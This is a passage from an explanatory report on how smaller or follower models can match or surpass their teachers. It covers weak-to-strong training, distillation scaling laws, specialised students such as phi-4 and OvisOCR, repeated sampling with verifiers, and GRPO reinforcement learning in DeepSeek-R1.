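In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made the weak teacher's answers trivial to copy by writing them into every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. It also fell, from about 80% to less than 5%, for students that gave weight to their own predictions. Copying was harder in the ordinary experiments, and larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

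Later theory supports much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a much simpler kind of model, whose error splits into variance, which comes from chance in the training sample, and bias, which comes from the limits of the model and its training method. If variance dominates the teacher's error, there is always some student whose error can shrink faster than the teacher's with more data. A student can also reduce the bias, but only under extra conditions.

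### Teachers in the main training stage

A developer can also use a teacher much earlier, by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities throughout its main training on ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple did this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They trained the students only to match the teacher's probabilities, not to predict the actual next token. They then measured each model's cross-entropy (lower is better) on real text it had not seen.

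Some students that were larger than their teachers reached a lower cross-entropy than the teachers did, but as the number of training tokens grew, the student's cross-entropy rose again until it matched the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues explain why the two end up matching: a larger network can represent whatever the smaller one computes, and with enough examples it will. They do not explain why the student does better at first. Perhaps it picks up the teacher's broad patterns before its quirks, but their experiments do not test that. The ceiling argument correctly predicts where the student ends up, but not how well a student that stops earlier will do.

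The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results has the form

$$L_{\text{student}}=L_{\text{teacher}}+(\text{a positive term that shrinks with student size and data}),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. Taken literally, it rules out a student that beats its teacher, so the evidence for the temporary lead comes from the individual runs and not from the formula.

They also compared distillation with ordinary training on real text. Distillation was more efficient when a suitable teacher already existed and the training budget was below a threshold that rose with the size of the student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation. They suggest developers could start with distillation and switch to real text later.

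Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, combined both signals, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the teacher and $1-\alpha$ on the real next token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, once with each of 24 teachers, and tried six values of $\alpha$. Positive numbers in the table mean the student did better than the same model trained on real text alone.

| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Perplexity, same text source | Perplexity, other sources | Accuracy, 15 tests |
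|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The smallest of these teachers improved the student's accuracy but made its predictions of text slightly worse. The accuracy gain was also small, at 1.3% of an average of about 40%, or half a percentage point. Lu and Liu report the result from the best of the six weights for each measure, which exaggerates small gains. The second row is more convincing because every measure improved with a teacher that had the same size and amount of training as the student but a different random seed, much as with the born-again image networks.

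Lu and Liu found that a model can still get some use out of a teacher it has already overtaken, provided real text gets most of the weight in training. Their results don't show a weak teacher lifting a student past it, because the student trained on real text alone already averaged 40.1% on the tests, against 37.8% for the smallest teacher in the table. The weakest teachers worked best at the lowest weight, 0.2, and training on the teacher alone was generally worse than mixing in real text. Busbridge and colleagues had found little difference between the two, so the value of mixing may depend on the teacher.

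### What a follower lab would have to supply

Random errors are the easiest for a follower to remove, because it can collect many answers from a frontier model and run its own model at a low temperature. But the frontier model's maker can lower the temperature too, so this gives the follower no lasting advantage. Collecting more answers doesn't help where the frontier model is consistently wrong, because they reinforce the mistake.

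Distillation in the main training stage requires the teacher's probabilities for billions of tokens, so the teacher has to be an open-weight model or an earlier model of the follower's. The follower still needs the text and computers for a full training run, and it has to learn from the real text to keep improving beyond the teacher.

Weak-to-strong training requires a student that already has most of the ability. OpenAI's experiments measured how much ability could be elicited from the large model by training it on correct answers, and the resulting score depended on the model's main training. A follower whose base model is weaker than its teacher's is in the same position as the 2023 chatbot copies. But if the base model is as good as the frontier's, the follower may hardly need a frontier teacher for tasks like the 22 in the language experiments, where a far weaker teacher was enough to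 recover most of the gap. Reward modelling is harder, because weak teachers conveyed little of what people prefer in a chatbot's answers. Even a follower with an excellent base model would have reason to pay for those judgments from a frontier model or from humans.

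## From 2023: small specialised models that beat larger general ones

A follower with a weak base model can still overtake a much larger teacher on a single task. Since 2023, several groups have trained small students on one kind of problem and reported that they outscored models tens or hundreds of times their size. The small models usually had far more training for the test than the large ones, and many do badly on even slightly different tasks.

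### Sentence puzzles and names in text

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to teach T5 models with between 220 million and 11 billion. Two of their four tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, one asks commonsense questions, and one sets arithmetic word problems. For each training example, PaLM wrote an answer and a short justification. The student learned to produce the two separately, by minimising

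$$L = L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda L_{\text{justification}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the justifications count. In use, the student gives only the answer, so the justifications add nothing to its running cost.

When people supplied the correct answers and PaLM supplied only the justifications, the students beat PaLM on all four tests. On e-SNLI, one of the sentence tests, the 220-million-parameter student was large enough to do so. That result came mostly from the human labels, since the same student scored 88.4% with the labels alone and 89.5% with PaLM's justifications added. The justifications helped more on ANLI, the other sentence test, where they raised the student's score from 43.6% to 49.6%.

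Students that trained on PaLM's own answers, with no human labels, still beat it on three of the four tests. A likely explanation is that some of PaLM's errors were random and averaged out. The exception was arithmetic, which had only 800 examples. The largest student did worse than PaLM there, but matched it after the researchers added unlabelled problems from another collection.

The comparison was uneven because PaLM saw about ten worked examples in its prompt, while the students trained on whole datasets. Hsieh and colleagues also trained a small model on the human labels to work on top of PaLM's output, and their students beat that combination too. They acknowledge that other ways of tuning PaLM might have done better.

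Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *UniversalNER*, used the same teacher (ChatGPT) and base model (LLaMA) as the failed chatbot copies, but trained for one task. That task, named entity recognition, is finding the people, places, diseases and other entities a text mentions and labelling each with its type. ChatGPT labelled 50,000 passages from a broad collection of English text. After cleaning, 45,889 passages remained, with about 240,000 entities of 13,020 types.

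They tested the students on 43 datasets from nine fields, including medicine, law and finance. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the entities it identifies that are correct with the share of the true entities it finds. ChatGPT averaged 34.9%, the 7-billion-parameter student 41.7% and the 13-billion-parameter student 43.4%. Vicuna, one of the general-purpose copies, scored more than 20 points below ChatGPT.

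ChatGPT's labels list only the types of entity that appear in a passage, so a student trained on them alone would never see a question whose answer is "none". Zhou and colleagues added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct answer, and this greatly improved the results. They gave ChatGPT no such training and prompted it with a template from earlier work. An entity counted only if its type and exact boundaries were right, so a model could lose the point by including "Dr" in a name. Some of the students' lead may therefore reflect familiarity with the format.

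Researchers still make this kind of comparison. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) gives general models one prompt per sentence, with no worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or repeated attempts.

### phi-4 and GPT-4o

Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and a much wider range than the earlier students. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, say that it substantially surpasses its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at answering science and mathematics questions. Their own results, with the same prompts and settings for both models, include the following:

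| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

GPT-4o scored higher on 11 of the 13 tests in the full comparison, though on one of them by only 0.2 points.

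Phi-4's lead in mathematics does not seem to come from test questions leaking into its training data. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the American AMC competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting that data, and it outscored much larger models. They treated reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, as a separate class. One of these, Alibaba's QwQ, averaged 124.5 out of 150 points on the same competitions but cost roughly ten times as much to run. So phi-4 had passed its teacher in mathematics, but by then other models had advanced the frontier.

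Filtering helps explain how phi-4 beat GPT-4o. For many of the training questions, the researchers generated several independent answers and kept the most common one. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. They also ran generated programs against tests. As a result, phi-4 learned from corrected answers from its teacher, whereas GPT-4o was tested without any voting or checking. Phi-4 also trained on carefully selected human writing, including tens of millions of problems and solutions. The researchers found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

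### Reading documents in 2026

Document parsing turns a picture of a page into text, keeping tables and formulas intact and everything in the right order. In July 2026 Alibaba released OvisOCR2, a parser with 0.8 billion parameters. According to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), two existing parsers of similar size, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5-Pro, labelled the real pages in its training data. OvisOCR2 scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench, a standard test of 1,651 pages, while those two parsers scored 94.93 and 95.75.

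Alibaba also improved accuracy in ways that did not depend on those parsers. Its staff checked samples of the labels against the original pages and discarded whole batches when errors were frequent. They also wrote artificial pages in HTML and generated both the image and its transcription from the same code, so those labels were exact. They then distilled the small model from a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained by reinforcement learning, with automatic scoring of text, tables and formulas.

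An independent test confirms OvisOCR2's lead over the two labelling parsers, but not over the best general models. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere, introduced PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 pages in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and recaptured by phone, photocopier or screenshot. OvisOCR2 averaged 75.1 out of 100, ahead of MinerU2.5-Pro at 70.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 69.2, but behind Claude Opus 5 at 77.1. The best of the 58 models was a general one, GLM-5.3-Flash, at 79.7, about a point ahead of the best specialist, TeleOCR.

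Alibaba's next version appears to have taken that lead. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 82.3 on PureDocBench, against 80.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the best general model they compared. They measured both scores themselves. OvisOCR3 also has 0.8 billion parameters, and it was trained on about 81 million examples with five teachers of 4 billion parameters each, one for each of five document tasks. The main text doesn't give the teachers' scores, so the result shows that a distilled specialist beat large general models, but not whether it beat its own teachers. The benchmark may also favour the Ovis models, because PureDocBench builds its pages from HTML, as Alibaba does for its artificial training pages.

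On two of the five tasks, Xia and colleagues gave the general models the same instructions or procedure as OvisOCR3, and the results were closer. OvisOCR3 was better than Qwen3.8-Max at locating figures and at detecting when a table continues on the next page. Qwen3.8-Max was better at rebuilding those tables (91.7 against 89.7) and at describing the figures (7.3 against 6.9 out of 10), although it also scored the descriptions.

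### Why so few parameters can be enough

Reading a page accurately takes little knowledge of the world. A general model uses its parameters for history, law, programming and much else, while a document parser can use nearly all of them for letters, tables and layouts. The base model of OvisOCR3 scored 56.0 on PureDocBench, and specialised training raised that by 26 points without adding any parameters.

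Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much compute such narrow training can save. For models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it finds that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. For a broad set of abilities, it tentatively estimates a several-fold saving. A follower that looked only at the MATH result would badly underestimate the compute needed to match a frontier model in general.

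### What the specialists lose

Factual recall suffers most clearly. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, while its predecessor, phi-3, scored 7.6 with the same number of parameters. A low score could partly mean that a model declines to answer when it is unsure. But the base version of phi-4 was also slightly worse than phi-3's on TriviaQA, another test of facts, while it was about nine points better on MATH. A student can learn a method of solving equations from many different examples, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately, and a small model has less room for them. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

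Specialists can also fail on a slightly different version of their own task. Xia and colleagues report scores on OmniDocBench and on MDPBench, which covers 17 languages and includes many photographed pages:

| Model | Type | OmniDocBench | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR2 | Specialist, 0.8 billion parameters | 96.6 | 69.0 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist, 1.2 billion parameters | 95.8 | 71.0 |
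| GLM-OCR | Specialist, 0.9 billion parameters | 95.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 92.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 93.7 | 86.4 |
| OvisOCR3 | Specialist, 0.8 billion parameters | 96.7 | 88.8 |

OvisOCR2 was nearly four points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the first test and more than 17 behind it on the second. OvisOCR3 no longer had this weakness after Alibaba added photographed and multilingual pages to the training data. A developer can therefore close a gap like this without a larger model, but only if they know about it.

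The losses are larger on related tasks. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, another leading parser, scored 96.3 on OmniDocBench but only 55.9 on OCRBench, which includes questions about the text in a picture. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general model of about the same size, scored 79.1 on OCRBench, so small size does not explain the difference.

### From one task to the frontier

When a specialised model beats a frontier model, it is mostly because it received training that the frontier model did not. The same training would probably help a larger model at least as much. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the larger of the two students learned more from the same data. Alibaba used a 4-billion-parameter teacher partly because reinforcement learning was less stable on the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The developer of a frontier model could usually regain the lead by fine-tuning its own model on the specialised model's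 data, if the task were worth the expense.

Phi-4 is stronger evidence than the parsers that a follower can surpass its teacher, because skill at mathematics and science is useful in far more situations than skill at reading tables, and phi-4's skill carried over to new competition problems. But it scored lower than its teacher on most other tests. Epoch AI's essay expresses doubt that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth, and no result in this section contradicts that.

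A follower might instead train hundreds of specialists and combine them. Document parsing offers a small test of this idea, because many parsers are already pipelines in which one step finds the tables, formulas and paragraphs on a page, and later steps read each of them. One pipeline, TeleOCR, had the highest score of all 58 models on PureDocBench's clean pages. But if the first step misses the edge of a table, the later steps cannot fully repair the mistake. On the recaptured pages, pipelines scored an average of 14.2 points lower than on clean pages, while general models scored an average of 9.3 points lower.

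A collection of specialists could do the work of a general model where someone can list the tasks in advance and divide them cleanly. To process invoices, for example, one model reads the page, another picks out the amounts, and ordinary software checks the total. Specialists would not be enough for a task that nobody had planned for, or for one that needs several abilities at once, such as noticing that a clause in a contract conflicts with a recent law. Some model also has to understand each new request, divide it up and judge whether the pieces fit together, and it would need much of the breadth that the specialists lack. Merging the specialists into one model, as Alibaba did with OvisOCR3's five teachers, makes them easier to run but does not add abilities that none of them had.

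## From 2024: repeated attempts and answer checking as a way past the teacher

A student can outscore its teacher without further training if it gets several attempts at each question and something picks out the right one. In 2024, researchers measured how much this could improve a weak model's results. By 2026, open-weight models that made and checked many attempts were matching some of the best results of closed models in mathematics.

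### How checked attempts add up

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A student that is right 30% of the time gets three attempts all wrong with probability $0.7^3=0.343$, so it finds the right answer 65.7% of the time. That beats a teacher that is right 60% of the time and has one attempt. But if the teacher also gets three attempts, it reaches 93.6%, and the student needs eight to match that.

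The calculation assumes a perfect verifier and an equal, independent chance of success on every attempt. In practice, some questions are much harder than others. If the student always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, extra attempts do not raise its score.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran a large test of repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults reported on GitHub, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would fix 57.9%, but the model fixed only 29.6%. With 250 attempts, it reached 56%.

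*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower rise. On any single problem, the failure rate does fall exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But a test usually contains many problems that the model has almost no chance of solving in one attempt, and these dominate the average failure rate after the first few attempts. The average then falls only as a power law, so each doubling of attempts removes roughly the same share of the remaining failures.

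### Five cheap attempts against one expensive one

Even so, 56% was well above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%, which came from a system combining GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues also compared prices, with the same supporting software for each model:

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
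| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These were weaker and stronger models, not students and their teachers, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A more serious limitation is that a fault counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and someone repairing a new fault would rarely have a finished set of tests for it.

Without such tests, most of the advantage disappeared. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a sample of MATH problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer without knowing it by taking the most common one (majority voting), scoring the attempts with a second model, or combining the two. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the best result only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

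Majority voting, like sampling at a low temperature, fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, so it will never select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something will be right with probability

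$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, so making more attempts cannot raise the limit. With $p=0.3$, the student is right 81% of the time if the verifier accepts a tenth of wrong answers, but only 46% if it accepts half of them. To beat the teacher's 60% accuracy on a single attempt, the student needs a verifier that accepts fewer than about 29% of wrong answers.

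Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on OpenAI's 164 programming problems. They let each model resample until a program passed the original tests, then ran that program on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the hidden ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

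More attempts can also do harm. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each undetected error, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Their verifiers were sparse sets of tests written by people, and better tests would raise the limit. A proof checker does not have this problem, because it examines every step of a proof written in a formal language.

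### Trading model size for search

Rather than start over each time, a model can use extra computing more cleverly by revising an earlier answer or running a tree search, in which a second model scores partial solutions and the first continues only the promising ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested both methods on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had fine-tuned for revising and checking. They compared this model with one about 14 times larger that gave one answer per question.

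To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computing, including their main training. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{training}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

times as much computing per question, where $D_{\text{training}}$ is the number of tokens in the main training and $D_{\text{use}}$ the number the larger model would write over its lifetime. The 3 is there because training on a token costs about three times as much as writing one. With $M=14$, a lightly used model ($D_{\text{use}}$ at 0.16 of $D_{\text{training}}$) can spend about 258 times as much on each question. A heavily used one, at 22 times, can spend only about 16 times as much.

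On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with search generally won, especially under light use. On the hardest questions, search helped very little, and the larger model was a better use of computing. When the model kept revising, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a way to choose among its versions. Snell and colleagues got the same accuracy with as little as a quarter of the computing by matching the method to the difficulty of the question, although they did not count the computing needed to estimate that difficulty.

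Later comparisons agree that the method has to fit the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that no method was always best, based on more than 30 billion tokens generated with eight open models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model can outscore a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems when the search method suits it. The difference in size is impressive, but MATH is the kind of test where search works best.

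### Search-heavy mathematics systems

Models can also search within a single attempt by writing a long chain of reasoning in which they try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. DeepSeek, a Chinese follower lab, used this method in V3.2-Speciale, a version of its general model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this version outscored Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on several benchmarks by using far more tokens to reason.

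*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) went much further. Its system, built on another DeepSeek base model, writes 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then selects the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its checks, and writes a new proof from every pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. If every new proof also gets 64 checks, a full run produces more than half a million outputs for one problem. The same model writes and checks the proofs, and its training began with grades from human experts.

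Experts judged that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On a separate set of olympiad-style proofs, it beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half, so a follower lab had reached the frontier on this kind of problem.

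Models can now solve many problems on smaller budgets when a proof checker is available. *h1* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, on a set of formal mathematics problems. It matched the 50 solutions of AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover, at an estimated cost of under $0.30 per problem. At $4.89 per problem it solved 64, against 66 for a newer DeepMind system. The checker guarantees only that a proof fits the formal statement, and the same work found some statements that did not express the intended problem.

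The evidence from ordinary written proofs is less consistent. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 IMO with a workflow of solving, reviewing and verifying. But in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), five models used the same search software, and no model below the frontier solved Problem 3 of that contest in any of 18 runs. The difference could be due to a better model, a better workflow or more lenient grading.

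Nvidia's official entry in the contest shows how much the grading can matter. It scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold, using 1,464 GPU-hours (about $4,400 at an assumed $3 an hour). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

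### Land's system

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that led ARC-AGI-2, a major benchmark, without any training of its own. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land, an independent researcher, collected up to 29 attempts at each puzzle and had three copies of GPT-5.2 read them all and choose among them.

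In the organisers' official results from February 2026, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72, and ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90.

All 29 attempts came from frontier models: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The result therefore shows that a combination of strong models can beat each of its members, not that a weak model can overtake strong ones. A follower trained on such a system's answers would have a better teacher than any single model on the market.

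At least one attempt was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, and the system got 128 right. The judges recovered seven that majority voting would have lost. In one of these, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges picked the single correct attempt. Elsewhere, every attempt relied on the same false assumption, so the judges had no correct answer to choose. Land notes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

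### From search to lasting ability

The gains described so far disappear when the model stops making extra attempts. A developer can keep them by training the model on its own successful attempts, so the training data no longer come from a teacher.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced this idea for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. A tree search, guided by a neural network, finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero as working the same way. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi.

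The ceiling argument still applies within each round, because the network can at best equal the search it copies. But the search uses the network, so the ceiling rises whenever the network improves.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a similar loop to language models. They started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and ten worked examples of commonsense reasoning. The model wrote a line of reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to generate the next round of reasoning and answers.

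The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed it the correct answer to each failed question and asked for reasoning that led there, then trained on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint. The final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. However, the filter checked only the answers, and with five choices per question, some bad reasoning will have reached the correct answer by luck.

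*Beyond Human Data* (2023) found that a method of this kind significantly improved a model's performance in mathematics and programming without making it worse at other tasks, and used little computing compared with the main training. The method needs a supply of problems and an automatic way to score the answers, and too many rounds can cause overfitting. The trained model also still did worse with one attempt per problem than with many. Stroebl and colleagues add that a verifier's mistakes end up in the training data as false labels.

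A developer can also run the loop on one problem at a time. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on its attempts at a single research problem, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The method set new records on almost all the problems tried, including one posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and a contest to write fast code for graphics processors. The previous records had needed closed frontier models, so an open model had beaten the frontier's published results, though only on problems where a program could score every attempt.

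### Whether followers can afford it

Search takes computing power, and follower labs usually have less of it than the leaders. In the example at the start of this section, the student needs about 2.6 times as many attempts as the teacher for the same chance of success, so it is cheaper if each attempt costs less than about 39% of the teacher's. DeepSeek's model in Brown and colleagues' comparison cost about 6% as much per attempt as GPT-4o. A follower can often afford the search for a contest, a research problem or a batch of training data, but a heavy search for millions of users is harder to afford. A lower price per attempt also doesn't help on problems that the student never solves.

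The leader can also run the same search on a better model. In the *AutoFyn* experiment, the shared software raised the score of the Chinese model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 out of 42, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points over its maker's own software. Part of this apparent catching up comes from the test's maximum score, which Claude Fable 5 reached with either software. With eight checked attempts each, the student and teacher from the example would score 94.2% and 99.9%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about six even though neither model had changed.

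## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and reinforcement learning on top of distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained mainly through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, all of which scored below R1. Other developers then applied reinforcement learning to models distilled from R1, and one of these models outscored R1 on several tests.

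### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It works with any way of scoring answers, including ratings from another model, but for mathematics, programming and logic DeepSeek relied mainly on automatic checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes four steps for each question:

1. The model writes a group of answers (16 in R1's case).
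2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, normally 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage is

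$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$.

A right answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be +2.65. If seven were right, each would get just +0.38, and the wrong one would get −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

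Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, a paper from Nvidia, use the simplest form of the update. It moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log p(o_i),$$

where $p(o_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer $o_i$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, and $\nabla\log p(o_i)$ is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer moves the parameters in the same direction. GRPO therefore resembles fine-tuning a model on its own answers, except that the right answers have positive weights and the wrong ones negative weights. DeepSeek's version also limits how much one update can change the model, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

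Neither formula includes a teacher, so the ceiling argument does not apply. A student can keep improving after it passes the model it copied, as long as it still gets some questions right and some wrong.

### Why a distilled start helps

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right with probability $p$ produces at least one right answer in a group of eight with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This happens in 0.8% of groups at $p=0.001$ and in 83% at $p=0.2$. A model with $p=0.001$ therefore has to write about 1,000 answers for each group it can learn from, while a model with $p=0.2$ has to write only about ten.

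Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can help a student succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin, even if the student remains weaker than its teacher. Distillation may also teach the student methods it would not have found alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that distillation extended the range of problems a base model could solve and that reinforcement learning did not, though other researchers dispute the finding about reinforcement learning.

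### R1-Zero

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning the model first. It used a template to prompt its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to reason and then answer. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the format was right. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers.

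The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this.

Other models had some influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To address this, its researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without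 copying another model's reasoning, although this one scored far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

Model size seems to matter a lot. In DeepSeek's earliest attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that training a base model on a lot of mathematics can partly make up for its small size.

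### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore did begin R1's training with distillation, but with R1-Zero as the teacher. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had human annotators and its chat model V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten answers.

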